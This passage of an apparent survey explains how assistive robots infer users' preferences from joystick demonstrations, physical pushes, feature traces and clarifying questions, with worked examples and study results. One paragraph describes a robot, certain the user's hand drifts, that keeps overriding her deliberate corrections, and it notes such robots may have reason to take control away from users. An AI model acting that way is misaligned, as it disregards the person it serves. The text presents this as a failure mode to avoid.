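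A researcher can test whether the woman's hand drifts left or she wants the cup on the left by reversing the joystick, so that pushing left moves the arm right. If her hand drifts left, the cup should now land to the right of the middle. If she steers well and wants the cup on the left, she will learn to push the other way and it will still land on the left. But a cup on the right could also mean that she wants it on the left with a normal joystick and on the right with a reversed one. Nobody would take that preference seriously, but ruling it out requires assuming that people care about where the cup goes and not how the joystick works, and the robot can't get that assumption from the recordings.

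### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't settle the cup example. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The user may want the cup 5 cm left of the middle and steer well, or want it in the middle and drift 5 cm left. Each explanation needs one number, so they are about equally long.

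The simplest explanations of a whole person's behaviour include absurd ones. Each explanation combines a planner and a reward function, and applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy with hardly any extra code. An explanation therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Both "she makes these movements and wants nothing" and "she wants to make exactly these movements" are close to this minimum, because each adds only a few lines to the policy.

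Choosing the simplest explanation also can't reliably separate what she wants from its opposite. Negating every reward and having the planner seek the worst result instead of the best leaves her predicted behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. These results hold for any programming language in which such basic operations are short to write. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

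Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept for a user's behaviour is longer than the absurd ones. It would have to record how far her hand drifts when she is fresh, tired or in a hurry, and people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

The theorem also uses a loose standard of simplicity. It counts two explanations as comparably simple if their lengths differ by no more than a fixed amount. But a robot that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit would turn a difference of 20 bits into odds of about a million to one. Such a robot could become very confident in the shorter explanation, though the theorem gives no reason to expect that explanation to be true.

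The robot can still predict what she will do, because all the explanations make the same predictions. It may also be able to learn her reward function once a designer has specified something about her planner. The Boltzmann model does this, as does Jonnavittula and Losey's assumption that she could have made simpler motions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and point out that people must share some of them, because people often agree about what someone else was trying to do. Their theorem doesn't establish how accurate such an assumption has to be.

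### What a slightly wrong model costs

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model of the person leads to a small error in the inferred reward. They studied robots that choose the single best-fitting reward function instead of keeping a probability distribution over many. They measured the model error by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every action the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge.

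Their Theorem 2 gives a discouraging result for any task with continuous actions, such as pushing a joystick at any angle, and any set of demonstrations. However small the error allowed in the robot's model of a person, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than that, who is most likely to give exactly those demonstrations, and whose reward the robot gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

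But this person is very strange. The proof changes the robot's model only at the exact actions in the recording. She might often push the joystick at 31.7 degrees and hardly ever at 31.6. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely in practice, and their Theorem 3 gives conditions under which the damage is limited:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

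Here $\theta^*$ is the reward the robot would infer with the right model, and $\tilde\theta$ is the one it infers with its own. The right-hand side averages the difference between the real person's behaviour $\pi^*$ and the model's prediction $\tilde\pi$ over the situations she gets into. The theorem requires that the right model would identify a single reward and that both models are strongly log-concave in the reward, where $c$ measures how strongly. Roughly, log-concavity means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails.

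The drifting hand can satisfy the conditions, for example when the landing spots scatter around their average in a bell curve and the robot's model has the right amount of scatter but no drift. With a drift of 5 cm, the bound is 25 square centimetres, which equals the squared error, because the robot puts the cup 5 cm from where she wants it. With a drift of 1 cm, the cup is off by 1 cm, so a small error in the model of her hand leads to a small error about where she wants the cup.

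The user who spills her coffee gets no such protection. In the earlier calculation, she could spill only 75% or 100%, while the robot assumed five possibilities. With $\beta = 5$, the robot gives each of her two real options about a forty-sixth of the probability it should, a divergence of 3.8. If the robot has to place her on a scale from −1 (wants to spill) to 1 (wants the cup level), the bound allows a squared error of about 28. The largest possible squared error on this scale is 4, so the theorem holds for her but puts no useful limit on the robot's error.

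Inexperienced users often have a mistaken idea of how the robot responds. Hong and colleagues prove that for tasks with finitely many situations and actions, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the mistake, but the multiplier can be large. It is 800 for a task with four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, which means a reward counts for 10% less with each step it is delayed. They prove a similar bound for people who give too little weight to future rewards.

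In practice, small errors in the model of the person went with small errors in the inferred reward, both in three gridworlds and in a spacecraft-landing game. The simulated people in the gridworlds underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too much about nearby rewards. In the game, the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and the robot has to infer where the pad is. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning to fly.

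They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate all ten, then moved the robot's model in stages from near-perfect flying towards this program. As they did, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but the robot had only one number to learn, and the researchers could improve its model because they already had a program that imitated the players. When a robot is in someone's home, the gap between its model and the truth is unknown.

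### Which errors the robot can ignore

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked the stricter question of which mistakes about the person do no harm. They count a learned reward function as good enough if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one or, less strictly, if the same policies are best under both. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and a finite number of situations and actions.

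Two reward functions provably rank all policies in the same order only if the differences between them come from three kinds of change. The first is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The second is adding a bonus that a later penalty cancels, such as a point for lifting a cup and a matching penalty for putting it down. The third is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

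An error in the model of a person is harmless only if she behaves as the model predicts for someone whose reward function is equivalent to hers. A wrong value of $\beta$ can be harmless because $\beta$ multiplies the reward, so the mistake only rescales what the robot learns. The drift does not meet this condition, because a woman who wants the cup in the middle but drifts left acts like someone who wants it on the left, and those two reward functions rank the motions differently.

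Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, allowed some error in the reward and worked out exactly when that error stays below a chosen limit. They concluded that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". An invented example shows how both this and Hong and colleagues' finding can be right, although the two seem to conflict.

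Suppose a woman wants a cup placed on the right, with a reward difference of 1, but her control is so unreliable ($\beta = 0.04$) that she chooses right only 51% of the time. If the joystick also registers 4% of her attempts to go right as attempts to go left, the cup ends up on the left 51% of the time. Given enough data, a robot that doesn't account for the joystick fault infers that she wants the cup on the left, about as strongly as she wants it on the right. The divergence between the model and her behaviour is less than 0.001. Hong and colleagues' bound still holds, but its multiplier, $2/c$, is more than 5,000.

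No robot would learn from a single user this way, because noticing a 51% tendency would take thousands of demonstrations. But the example shows that users with the least reliable control are most at risk, because a smaller systematic error can reverse what the robot learns about them.

### Learning how she teaches as well as what she wants

If the robot can't be sure how a person turns wishes into actions, it can try to learn that too. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, give the robot a joint belief over the reward $\theta$ and the user's teaching strategy $\phi$, and update both after each action $u$ in situation $x$:

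$$b^{t+1}(\theta, \phi) \;\propto\; b^t(\theta, \phi)\; P(u^t \mid x^t, \theta, \phi)$$

In one simulation, a robot sorts screws into short and long. The user points at one short screw each time, and the robot has to work out where "short" ends. Some users tend to point at the longest screw they would still call short, while others pick a short one at random, so the same gesture means different things from different people. Across 100,000 simulated users, the robot that learned each user's strategy made fewer mistakes than robots that assumed one strategy for everybody. Over repeated rounds, this held even when 90% of users followed the more informative strategy and the robot initially assumed that the two were equally common.

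In the main test, simulated users showed the robot which way to move from every square of an 8-by-8 grid. Some leaned towards squares with a high immediate reward and others towards squares with a low one. Losey and O'Malley varied the number of features (4, 8 or 16) and the reliability of the users, with 100 users for each of the nine combinations. In all nine, the robot with the joint belief lost significantly less reward than robots that assumed an extreme lean one way or the other. It also estimated the reward more accurately, except in one combination where it tied with one of them.

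These alternatives were easy to beat because neither used the standard assumption that the user doesn't lean either way. A tired user would also give far fewer than the complete set of 64 arrows. And the robot couldn't always identify the strategy, because the most reliable users gave such similar demonstrations that it couldn't work out how strongly they leaned towards high rewards.

That difficulty is much worse for the drifting hand. Suppose the robot starts with beliefs about the spot she wants and the drift of her hand, each centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Many demonstrations show that the two add up to 5 cm to the left. The robot's best estimate is then that she wants the cup 2.5 cm to the left and drifts another 2.5 cm, with a standard deviation of 3.5 cm for each. More demonstrations cannot narrow this down. A joint belief at least represents the uncertainty correctly,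 whereas a robot that assumes she has no drift becomes certain that she wants the cup on the left.

### Learning the errors from data

In Losey and O'Malley's approach, the designer has to list the possible strategies. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do without such a list by training a neural network to act as the planner. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they still had to assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They then separately tested two further assumptions, that the robot already knows the person's reward for some tasks and that the person is close to perfectly rational.

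Their simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids. One was rational, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each also had a noisy version, for a total of twelve. The robot received 8,000 demonstrations, and the researchers measured how much of the available reward it earned by planning with what it had learned.

| What the robot assumed about the demonstrator | Average share of the available reward |
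|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, with known rewards for 7,000 of the tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, starting from near-perfect rationality | 86.4% |
| Learned planner, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The bottom row illustrates the theorem. Without a starting point near rationality, nothing steered the network towards the true reward rather than the many others that fitted. When the researchers moved the walls and had the network predict the rational demonstrator's next move, this version was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near rationality. So the version that predicted the demonstrator best had learned almost nothing about what she wanted. A designer who judges a robot's model by how well it predicts the user could therefore choose the wrong one.

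Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but using a neural network as the planner reduced the reward. With a rational demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, robots will need to combine learning with knowledge about particular human errors. Eight thousand demonstrations are also too many for a person who can manage three. A robot could learn the planner from many users and adapt it to each one, but this would require assuming that each user's errors resemble those of the others.

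### When mistakes tell the robot more

Errors don't always hide what a person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a robot with the right model of someone's irrationality can sometimes learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person.

Under the Boltzmann model, how often a user picks the better of two places for the cup shows how much she cares. With $\beta = 1$, picking it 73% of the time means a reward difference of 1, and 95% means a difference of 3. A perfectly rational user always picks the better place, so her choices don't show how much she cares. Chan and colleagues prove that in some two-action problems, a rational person's behaviour gives no information about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour identifies it completely. The proof assumes that the robot knows the person's policy, including the exact percentages,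 which it could estimate only roughly from a handful of demonstrations.

Researchers tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards. With enough data, seven of the eight had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than rational behaviour did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

In a driving simulation, the robot had to decide which of four rewards a driver had, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward they had, but those who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. With a correct model of the seven-step drivers, the robot's average score was equivalent to giving the true reward a probability of 25%, the same as guessing. For the three-step drivers,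 it was equivalent to 50%.

Something similar could happen with a drifting hand. If correcting the drift takes effort, a user may let the arm wander over an empty table but correct it near her face or a full glass. Where she corrects it would show what matters to her, which a user with perfect control would never reveal. None of these studies tested this. The simulated people in Chan's and Shah's experiments misjudged risks or planned badly, but they carried out the actions they chose.

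The benefit also depends on having the right model. When the robot treated irrational people as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial belief. A robot given the kind of irrationality, but not its exact strength, often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. For the woman with the joystick, this suggests that a rough estimate of her drift may be much better than none.

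### What other evidence can add

An assistive robot is in a better position than the one in the theorem because it can use evidence besides demonstrations. Each additional source also requires an assumption about how it relates to what the user wants.

| Evidence | What it can show | What the robot has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of the arm and joystick | Which motions nobody could make with this device | The model of the device is accurate, and she knows what the device can do |
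| Clinical test or calibration | How far she misses when someone asks her to aim at a spot | She tries to do as asked, and makes the same errors at home |
| Her own words | Where she says she wants the cup | She understands the question, means what the robot takes her to mean, and would give the same answer tomorrow |

Physics is the most secure of the three, but it can't show whether the drift reflects a preference or a limitation, because a joystick that can put the cup on the left can also put it in the middle. Physics helps when the device causes the problem.

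Calibration relies on a small version of Shah and colleagues' assumption that the robot knows the reward for some tasks. Suppose a therapist asks the woman to steer to a marked spot and finds that she drifts 5 cm left, give or take 1 cm. From this and her demonstrations, the robot infers that she wants the cup in the middle, give or take about 1 cm instead of 3.5. But if she was tired that day and usually drifts only 2 cm, she wants the cup 3 cm to the left, and the robot will be just as confident in the wrong answer. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably make different errors in different tasks.

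Asking a user where she wants the cup is quicker than inferring it from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people's assessments of their own values and rationality vary, even with the order of the questions. This objection is serious when the question is how rational she is, but weaker when it is which side of the tray she prefers. Words are less useful for the details that made demonstrations attractive, such as how sharply the robot's arm should turn near her shoulder.

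Tests and answers are behaviour too, so the theorem also covers them. Someone who says "in the middle, please" might always say the opposite of what she wants. The same is true in every conversation between a patient and a therapist. But assuming that she is trying to answer honestly is a far weaker assumption than assuming that she could have steered the arm anywhere, and it is easier to check with people who know her.

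Evidence about the cause of her behaviour could tell us more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, whom she may want to beat or to flatter by letting him win. She bets on a strong hand. She may have judged it by the cards, expecting to win and wanting the money, or by Bob's confidence, expecting to lose and wanting to please him. The bet is the same either way, but someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell which was true, provided they knew what each part of it meant. For the drifting hand, the nearest equivalent might be measuring involuntary muscle activity, which doesn't depend on the user trying to do what the therapist asks.

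The robot's assumption about her hand also affects how it responds when she corrects it. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences has a reason to take control away from that person. Suppose the woman does want the cup on the left, but the robot is certain that her hand drifts. It moves the cup to the middle, and she pushes the joystick left. The robot treats this as more drift and corrects it again. If the robot had kept even a 5% probability that she wanted the cup on the left, and she were 20 times as likely to say "leave it on the left" if she wanted it there as if she didn't, hearing her say so once would have raised that probability to 51%.

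## Pushing the arm to correct it, and preferences the robot cannot represent

A person who can't steer a robot through a whole task may still be able to push its arm when it goes wrong. Suppose a robot carrying coffee to a wheelchair tray passes too close to the user's face, and she pushes the arm away. Robots built to work near people usually give way to such a push and then return to their planned path, so she has to keep pushing until the cup is past her. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot instead treat the push as evidence that its reward function is wrong, and change the rest of its motion accordingly.

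### How a push changes the reward function

The robot starts with a guess at the weights $\theta$ and plans the best motion under them, $\xi_R$. When the user pushes, the robot bends this plan in the direction of the push:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H$$

$U_H$ holds the force of her push at the moment she makes it and zero at all other times. The matrix $A$ spreads the change over neighbouring points so that the path curves smoothly, and $\mu$ sets how far it bends for a given force. The start and the goal stay where they were. The robot takes the bent path, $\xi_H$, as the motion she wanted, and compares its features with those of the plan:

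$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

A feature's weight increases if the feature is higher on her path than on the robot's, and decreases if it is lower. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much the weights change. The robot then plans the rest of the motion with the new weights, and repeats this at every moment while she is pushing.

Suppose the robot has two features, clearance from her face and how level the cup is, with weights of 0.2 and 1.0. Her push raises the clearance score from 1 to 3 but also twists the gripper a little, lowering the levelness score from 5 to 4. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight on clearance rises to 0.4 and the weight on levelness falls to 0.9. The robot will now keep further from her face, as she wanted, but the unintended twist also makes it give slightly lower priority to keeping her coffee from spilling.

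The rule comes from the Boltzmann model, as Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) show in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. In full, the model would compare her intended motion with every other motion she could have intended, which takes too long while the arm is moving. They approximate that sum around the robot's own plan, which leaves:

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \approx \exp\big(\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi_H) - \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi_R) - \lambda\|\xi_H - \xi_R\|^2\big)$$

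The last term represents the effort of pushing. It doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it drops out when the robot looks for the best weights.

This shortcut also helps users with limited movement. The robot compares only its own plan and the user's corrected version, so it doesn't need the kind of list that led to its mistake about the spilled coffee. It still assumes that the correction improved the motion, and it keeps only a single best estimate of the weights, with no measure of uncertainty.

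Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a seven-joint JACO arm carrying a cup. Ten people aged 18 to 34, all with technical backgrounds, corrected the arm when it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table or passed over a laptop. They tried each task twice with a robot that learned from their pushes and twice with one that gave way and then returned to its plan. Each run lasted 15 seconds.

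With the learning robot, participants used less force, pushed for less time and got closer to the intended motion ($p < 0.0001$ for each). On seven-point scales, they gave the learning robot an average of 5.1 for how well it understood them, and the other robot 1.7. They did not find the learning robot more predictable, and one participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

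These are large differences, but the tasks gave the robot little opportunity to learn the wrong preference. It represented only two features in each task, speed and the one that needed correcting. The researchers also chose the goal and showed participants the desired motion beforehand, so participants weren't teaching their own preferences.

### Correcting one feature at a time

It is hard to push a jointed arm in one direction without also turning it, as the twisted gripper in the example shows. The same team addressed this problem in a 2018 follow-up, whose abstract appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave*. Their new rule assumes that a person means to change only one feature at a time, though she can change a different one a moment later.

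In principle, the robot works out how its plan would change if it adjusted each weight alone, then picks the feature whose change looks most like her push. That calculation is also too slow during a push, so in practice the robot adjusts only the weight of the feature that changed most. In a user study that compared the two rules, people taught the robot better when it learned one feature at a time.

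The rule helps a user only when her unintended changes are smaller than her intended ones. The invented example can show both cases, with starting weights of 0.2 on clearance and 1.0 on levelness.

| Her push | Weights after updating both features | Weights after updating one |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance up by 2, levelness down by 1 | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.4 and 1.0 |
| Clearance up by 1, levelness down by 2 | 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

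In the top row, the new rule ignores the accidental twist. In the bottom row, a user with a weak wrist twists the gripper more than she moves it. The robot infers that she wanted to tilt the cup, so it lowers the weight on keeping the cup level and learns nothing about clearance from her face. The older rule is better for her because it lets the robot learn at least part of what she meant. The comparison also depends on how the designer scales the features, because centimetres of clearance and degrees of tilt must be on a common scale before the robot can determine which changed most.

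The robot also learns less from a weaker push. A push with half the force bends the plan half as far, so it changes the weights roughly half as much. A weaker user can make up for this by pushing for longer, or the designer can raise $\mu$ so that the robot learns more from a light push. But a higher $\mu$ also makes the robot learn more from a spasm or an accidental knock, because the rule treats every contact as deliberate.

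*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) identifies three assumptions behind earlier work on corrections: people step in only when the robot's motion differs significantly from what they want, they can predict accurately whether a correction is necessary, and they trade precision against physical effort. A user who finds every push exhausting may let quite serious faults pass, and one who moves slowly has to anticipate a fault well before it happens. If a user doesn't push, $\xi_H$ and $\xi_R$ are identical and the update rule leaves the weights unchanged, so the robot doesn't treat her inaction as approval, but it doesn't improve either.

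### Correcting the robot after it has finished

A user who can't react in time could wait until the robot stops and then show it a better motion. Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023) at Delft University of Technology tested this in *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*. After the robot carries out its plan, the user guides the arm by hand through the whole motion she wants. The robot applies the same update rule to the difference between the two motions, then tries again.

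They also let people teach the path and the speed separately. To teach speed, the user moves the arm along a fixed straight line, so she doesn't have to steer at the same time. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that pushing the arm during a task can't easily teach speed. The bent path shows where the user wanted the arm to go, but not how fast.

Fourteen people aged 23 to 36 took part, and six had used robot arms before. After about ten minutes of practice, they taught a Franka arm to carry tomatoes past an obstacle. Unlike the people in Bajcsy's study, they chose their own preferences. For example, some wanted the arm to slow down near the obstacle, and others wanted it to speed up. The robot then applied what it had learned to two new layouts.

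Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds guiding the robot before they were satisfied, and most needed no further demonstrations for the new layouts. One, who was strict about height, had to give three rounds of feedback in the first layout. Participants reported low mental and physical workload, but they had no other method to compare it with. The 16.5 seconds excludes the practice and the computer's planning time, which could run to a few minutes.

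In another experiment, the researchers told participants which preferences to teach and measured how far the robot's path was from their own demonstrations. The average gap was about 15 centimetres in all three layouts, or 14%, 20% and 17% of the distance from start to goal. The researchers noted that the robot seemed to do best in the layout with the longest distance, but this was true only in percentage terms. Participants still rated these paths clearly above decoys that broke one of the preferences and were 19 to 29 centimetres off on average. An error of 15 centimetres may not matter when a robot is carrying tomatoes past a bag, but it could when the arm is moving a cup to someone's mouth.

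The robot could learn these preferences because the researchers had given it features for height, distance from the obstacle, which side to pass on, and speed. They had to tune these features by hand. They also warn that a strong preference for staying close to an object can produce a path that briefly hits it.

### When the robot has no feature for what she wants

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who wants a robot to carry her cups close to the table. The robot has no feature for height, so it attributes her pushes to the features it does have. Even a robot that keeps a full probability distribution over reward functions has this problem, because the distribution shows which candidate is most likely but not whether any of them is right.

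Their solution is for the robot to estimate $\beta$ together with the reward, instead of fixing it in advance:

$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(u_H \mid \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta)$$

Here $u_H$ is her push or demonstration. If some reward function explains it well, the robot infers a high $\beta$ and learns as usual. If none does, the robot infers a low $\beta$, which makes all pushes about equally likely whatever she wants, so it learns very little from the push.

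In an invented example, the robot's only feature is clearance from the user's face, and it assigns equal probability to her wanting more or less of it. Its model allows her to push the arm away from her face (changing clearance by 1), towards her face (−1) or down. Pushing down also swings the arm slightly towards her, changing clearance by −0.2. She wants the cup lower, so she pushes down. With $\beta$ fixed at 5, the robot then assigns an 88% probability to her wanting the arm closer to her face. If it instead starts with equal probabilities that $\beta$ is 5 or 0, the probability that $\beta$ is 0 rises to 97%, and the probability that she wants the arm closer rises only from 50% to 51%.

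This prevents a harmful mistake, but the robot still carries the cup too high. The robot can also miss the problem altogether. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the known features may explain a push fairly well by coincidence, and the robot then treats the rest as ordinary noise. The more features it has, the more often this will happen. Further pushes can expose the mistake, since each may fit some reward function while no single function fits them all, but it takes many of them.

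A user's unsteady hand can also look like a missing feature, because her pushes may fit no reward function well even when the robot has every feature she cares about. The robot estimates a low $\beta$ in both cases, so it may learn least from the people who find it hardest to push again. Calibrating her pushes, as Gopinath and colleagues did with a breath test, could help the robot estimate how much unsteadiness to expect.

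### Teaching the missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for the user to fill a gap once the robot has detected it. When the estimate of $\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot prompts the user for "feature traces", short guided motions from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, the user places the gripper above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this several times, in different directions and from different heights.

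The robot trains a small neural network, $\phi$, to give each position a value between 0 and 1. Every earlier point on a trace should have a higher value than every later point. The network treats each pair as a comparison that the user usually gets right:

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

Here $s \succ s'$ means that the feature is stronger at $s$ than at $s'$. The robot also assumes that all traces start at about the same value and end at about the same value. It then adds the new feature to its list and can now use the push it couldn't explain to set the feature's weight.

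Even a short trace yields many comparisons, since the traces in the experiments averaged 39 points, which makes 741 pairs. This should make traces fairly tolerant of a tremor. If a shaking hand swapped 19 separate pairs of neighbouring points, only 19 of the 741 comparisons would be wrong, or 2.6%.

A user's limited reach is more of a problem. By default, the robot assumes that the feature has fallen to zero at the end of a trace. If the user wants the arm 40 centimetres from the laptop but can only move it 20 centimetres away, the robot learns that 20 is far enough. Bobu and colleagues allow for this with an optional rating from 0 to 10 at each end of a trace. The user could stop at 20 centimetres and rate the feature as 5, but would have to know that the robot needs the rating.

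In the method's first test, an expert taught a JACO arm six features, including keeping a cup upright and staying out of people's personal space. With enough traces, the network learned most of them well, though it had trouble with a feature that discouraged passing between two objects. The results were not good when the network was given both positions and orientations, so it was given only one or the other. A designer would therefore need some idea of what sort of feature was missing.

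The expert tests also compared the method with a neural network that learned a whole reward function from demonstrations. The robot that learned from traces got closer to the true reward in three tasks, whatever the amount of data. Its error fell steadily with more traces, while the other network's error did not fall consistently with more demonstrations.

In the user study, 12 people from the campus taught three features to a simulated arm. Eleven were men, and all were aged 18 to 30 with technical backgrounds. They dragged the arm across a screen with a cursor because the pandemic prevented them from using the real one. Each person practised on another feature, saw a picture of what the robot had learned from it, and then gave ten traces for each of the three features.

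The 12 participants taught features that were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. Their features did not differ significantly from the expert's ($p = 0.096$), but with so few people this is weak evidence that the two were equally good. Rewards built on the participants' features were still more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, but an expert supplied the pushes that set the weights.

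The researchers told participants which features to teach and showed them what each one looked like. A real user would have to notice herself which feature the robot was missing. Bobu and colleagues argue that she will know, because her own push started the process, but accept that a feature like comfort may be too abstract for anyone to trace.

### Telling the user what the robot is unsure about

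The robot can also have the right feature and still learn too little about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright and lets the arm pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care how close the arm gets to the laptop or was too focused on the cup to correct it.

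They represent attention by giving every feature its own $\beta_i$:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i \theta_i \Phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

If $\beta_i$ is near zero, the robot can't learn the weight $\theta_i$ from the demonstrations, because they look the same whatever the weight is. To find features like this, the robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the cup's tilt stays within a few degrees but its distance from the laptop ranges from 10 to 60 centimetres, the distance is more likely to be the feature with a near-zero $\beta_i$. The robot decides how much variation suggests this by comparing it with the variation from simulated demonstrators who either pursue a feature or ignore it. A language model can first remove features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork.

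The robot then explains the gap in a fixed sentence, for example that it is uncertain how to handle the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on the laptop. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it gives the laptop a high $\beta_i$ in the new ones and a low $\beta_i$ in the old ones, and does the reverse for the other features. In simulation, this method recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about features at random.

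Twelve people with an average age of 28.5 and moderate experience of robots then tried it with a Franka arm. They gave three demonstrations of each of two tasks in each of three conditions, moving the arm by hand to carry a mug to the edge of a table. One task involved distance from a person and the other distance from a laptop. The table shows how much the demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, on a normalized scale, and how many people preferred each condition.

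| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 2 |
| Performed the motion it had learned so far | −0.016 | 5 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 | 5 |

Only naming the feature improved the reward, and the difference from the other two conditions was significant ($p < 0.001$). But the gain was small, and most of it came from the way the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without that weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation made the reward worse by 0.017. With the weighting applied in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation mattered mainly because it justified the robot's assumption that people were paying attention to the laptop.

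The wording of the explanation also caused confusion. When told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants kept the arm as far away as they could, while others showed how close it could safely come. The explanation didn't make demonstrating feel like less work, which is unsurprising because participants moved the same arm the same number of times. The researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could identify what was missing from real people's demonstrations.

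With disabled users, the robot might misjudge which features have been demonstrated clearly. A tremor makes the cup's tilt vary however carefully the user tries to hold it level, so the robot would ask her to focus on the tilt when she already was. The robot would never ask the woman whose joystick makes her spill 75% of her coffee every time, because her spills hardly vary and it would conclude that she had shown it clearly how to carry coffee. The robot could use the variation among simulated demonstrators to judge a user's variation only if they shared her limitations.

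Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters and collect demonstrations only if it does. If a user tires after three demonstrations, the robot would do better to start with a question she can answer in one word than to ask for three more demonstrations.

### What each method requires of the user

| Method | Strength and reach | Timing | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
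| Pushing the moving arm | Reach the arm and push hard enough to bend its path | Push while the robot is making the mistake | Know which way to push, and try to change one thing at a time |
| Guiding the arm after each run | Hold the arm from start to goal | No hurry | Know which preferences the robot can learn |
| Tracing a missing feature | Move the arm about ten times, or drag it on a screen | No hurry | Know what is missing and where to start each trace |
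| Demonstrating after an explanation | Guide the arm through several more full motions | No hurry | Interpret what the robot says it is unsure about |

The experiments on pushing, guiding, tracing and explanation described here had a total of 48 participants, and none of the papers reports that any had a disability. Bajcsy's participants pushed a JACO, an arm that mounts on a wheelchair.

A user who can't push the arm might nudge it with her joystick instead, since the update rule needs only a corrected path. A joystick could give cleaner corrections than a push, because in a mode that controls only the gripper's position, she can move the cup away from her face without tilting it. This suits the rule that learns one feature at a time. But if the joystick is in the wrong mode when the robot makes its mistake, the cup may have passed her before she can switch modes. None of these studies tested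 joystick corrections.

Dragging a simulated arm with a cursor, as participants did in the study of feature traces, may be more promising, although the researchers adopted this method only because of the pandemic and some participants found it frustrating. A person who operates a computer with her head or eyes could do it without strength or reach, and could rest between traces. Simulation would also be safer for some features, because to teach a real robot how far to stay from her face, she would have to begin each trace with the arm right next to it.

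## Comparisons and speech, tested with people with paralysis

A person who can't push a robot's arm or steer it through a task may still know which of two motions they prefer. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) ask users only for this choice. The user watches two motions and picks one, and the robot updates its estimate of the user's reward function. Sadigh and colleagues note that people often struggle to demonstrate a motion for an arm with many joints, and even to say how much reward a motion deserves.

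### What a single choice can show

The robot can use the same Boltzmann model as before, with a known choice set of only two motions, $A$ and $B$. The probability that she picks $A$ is then:

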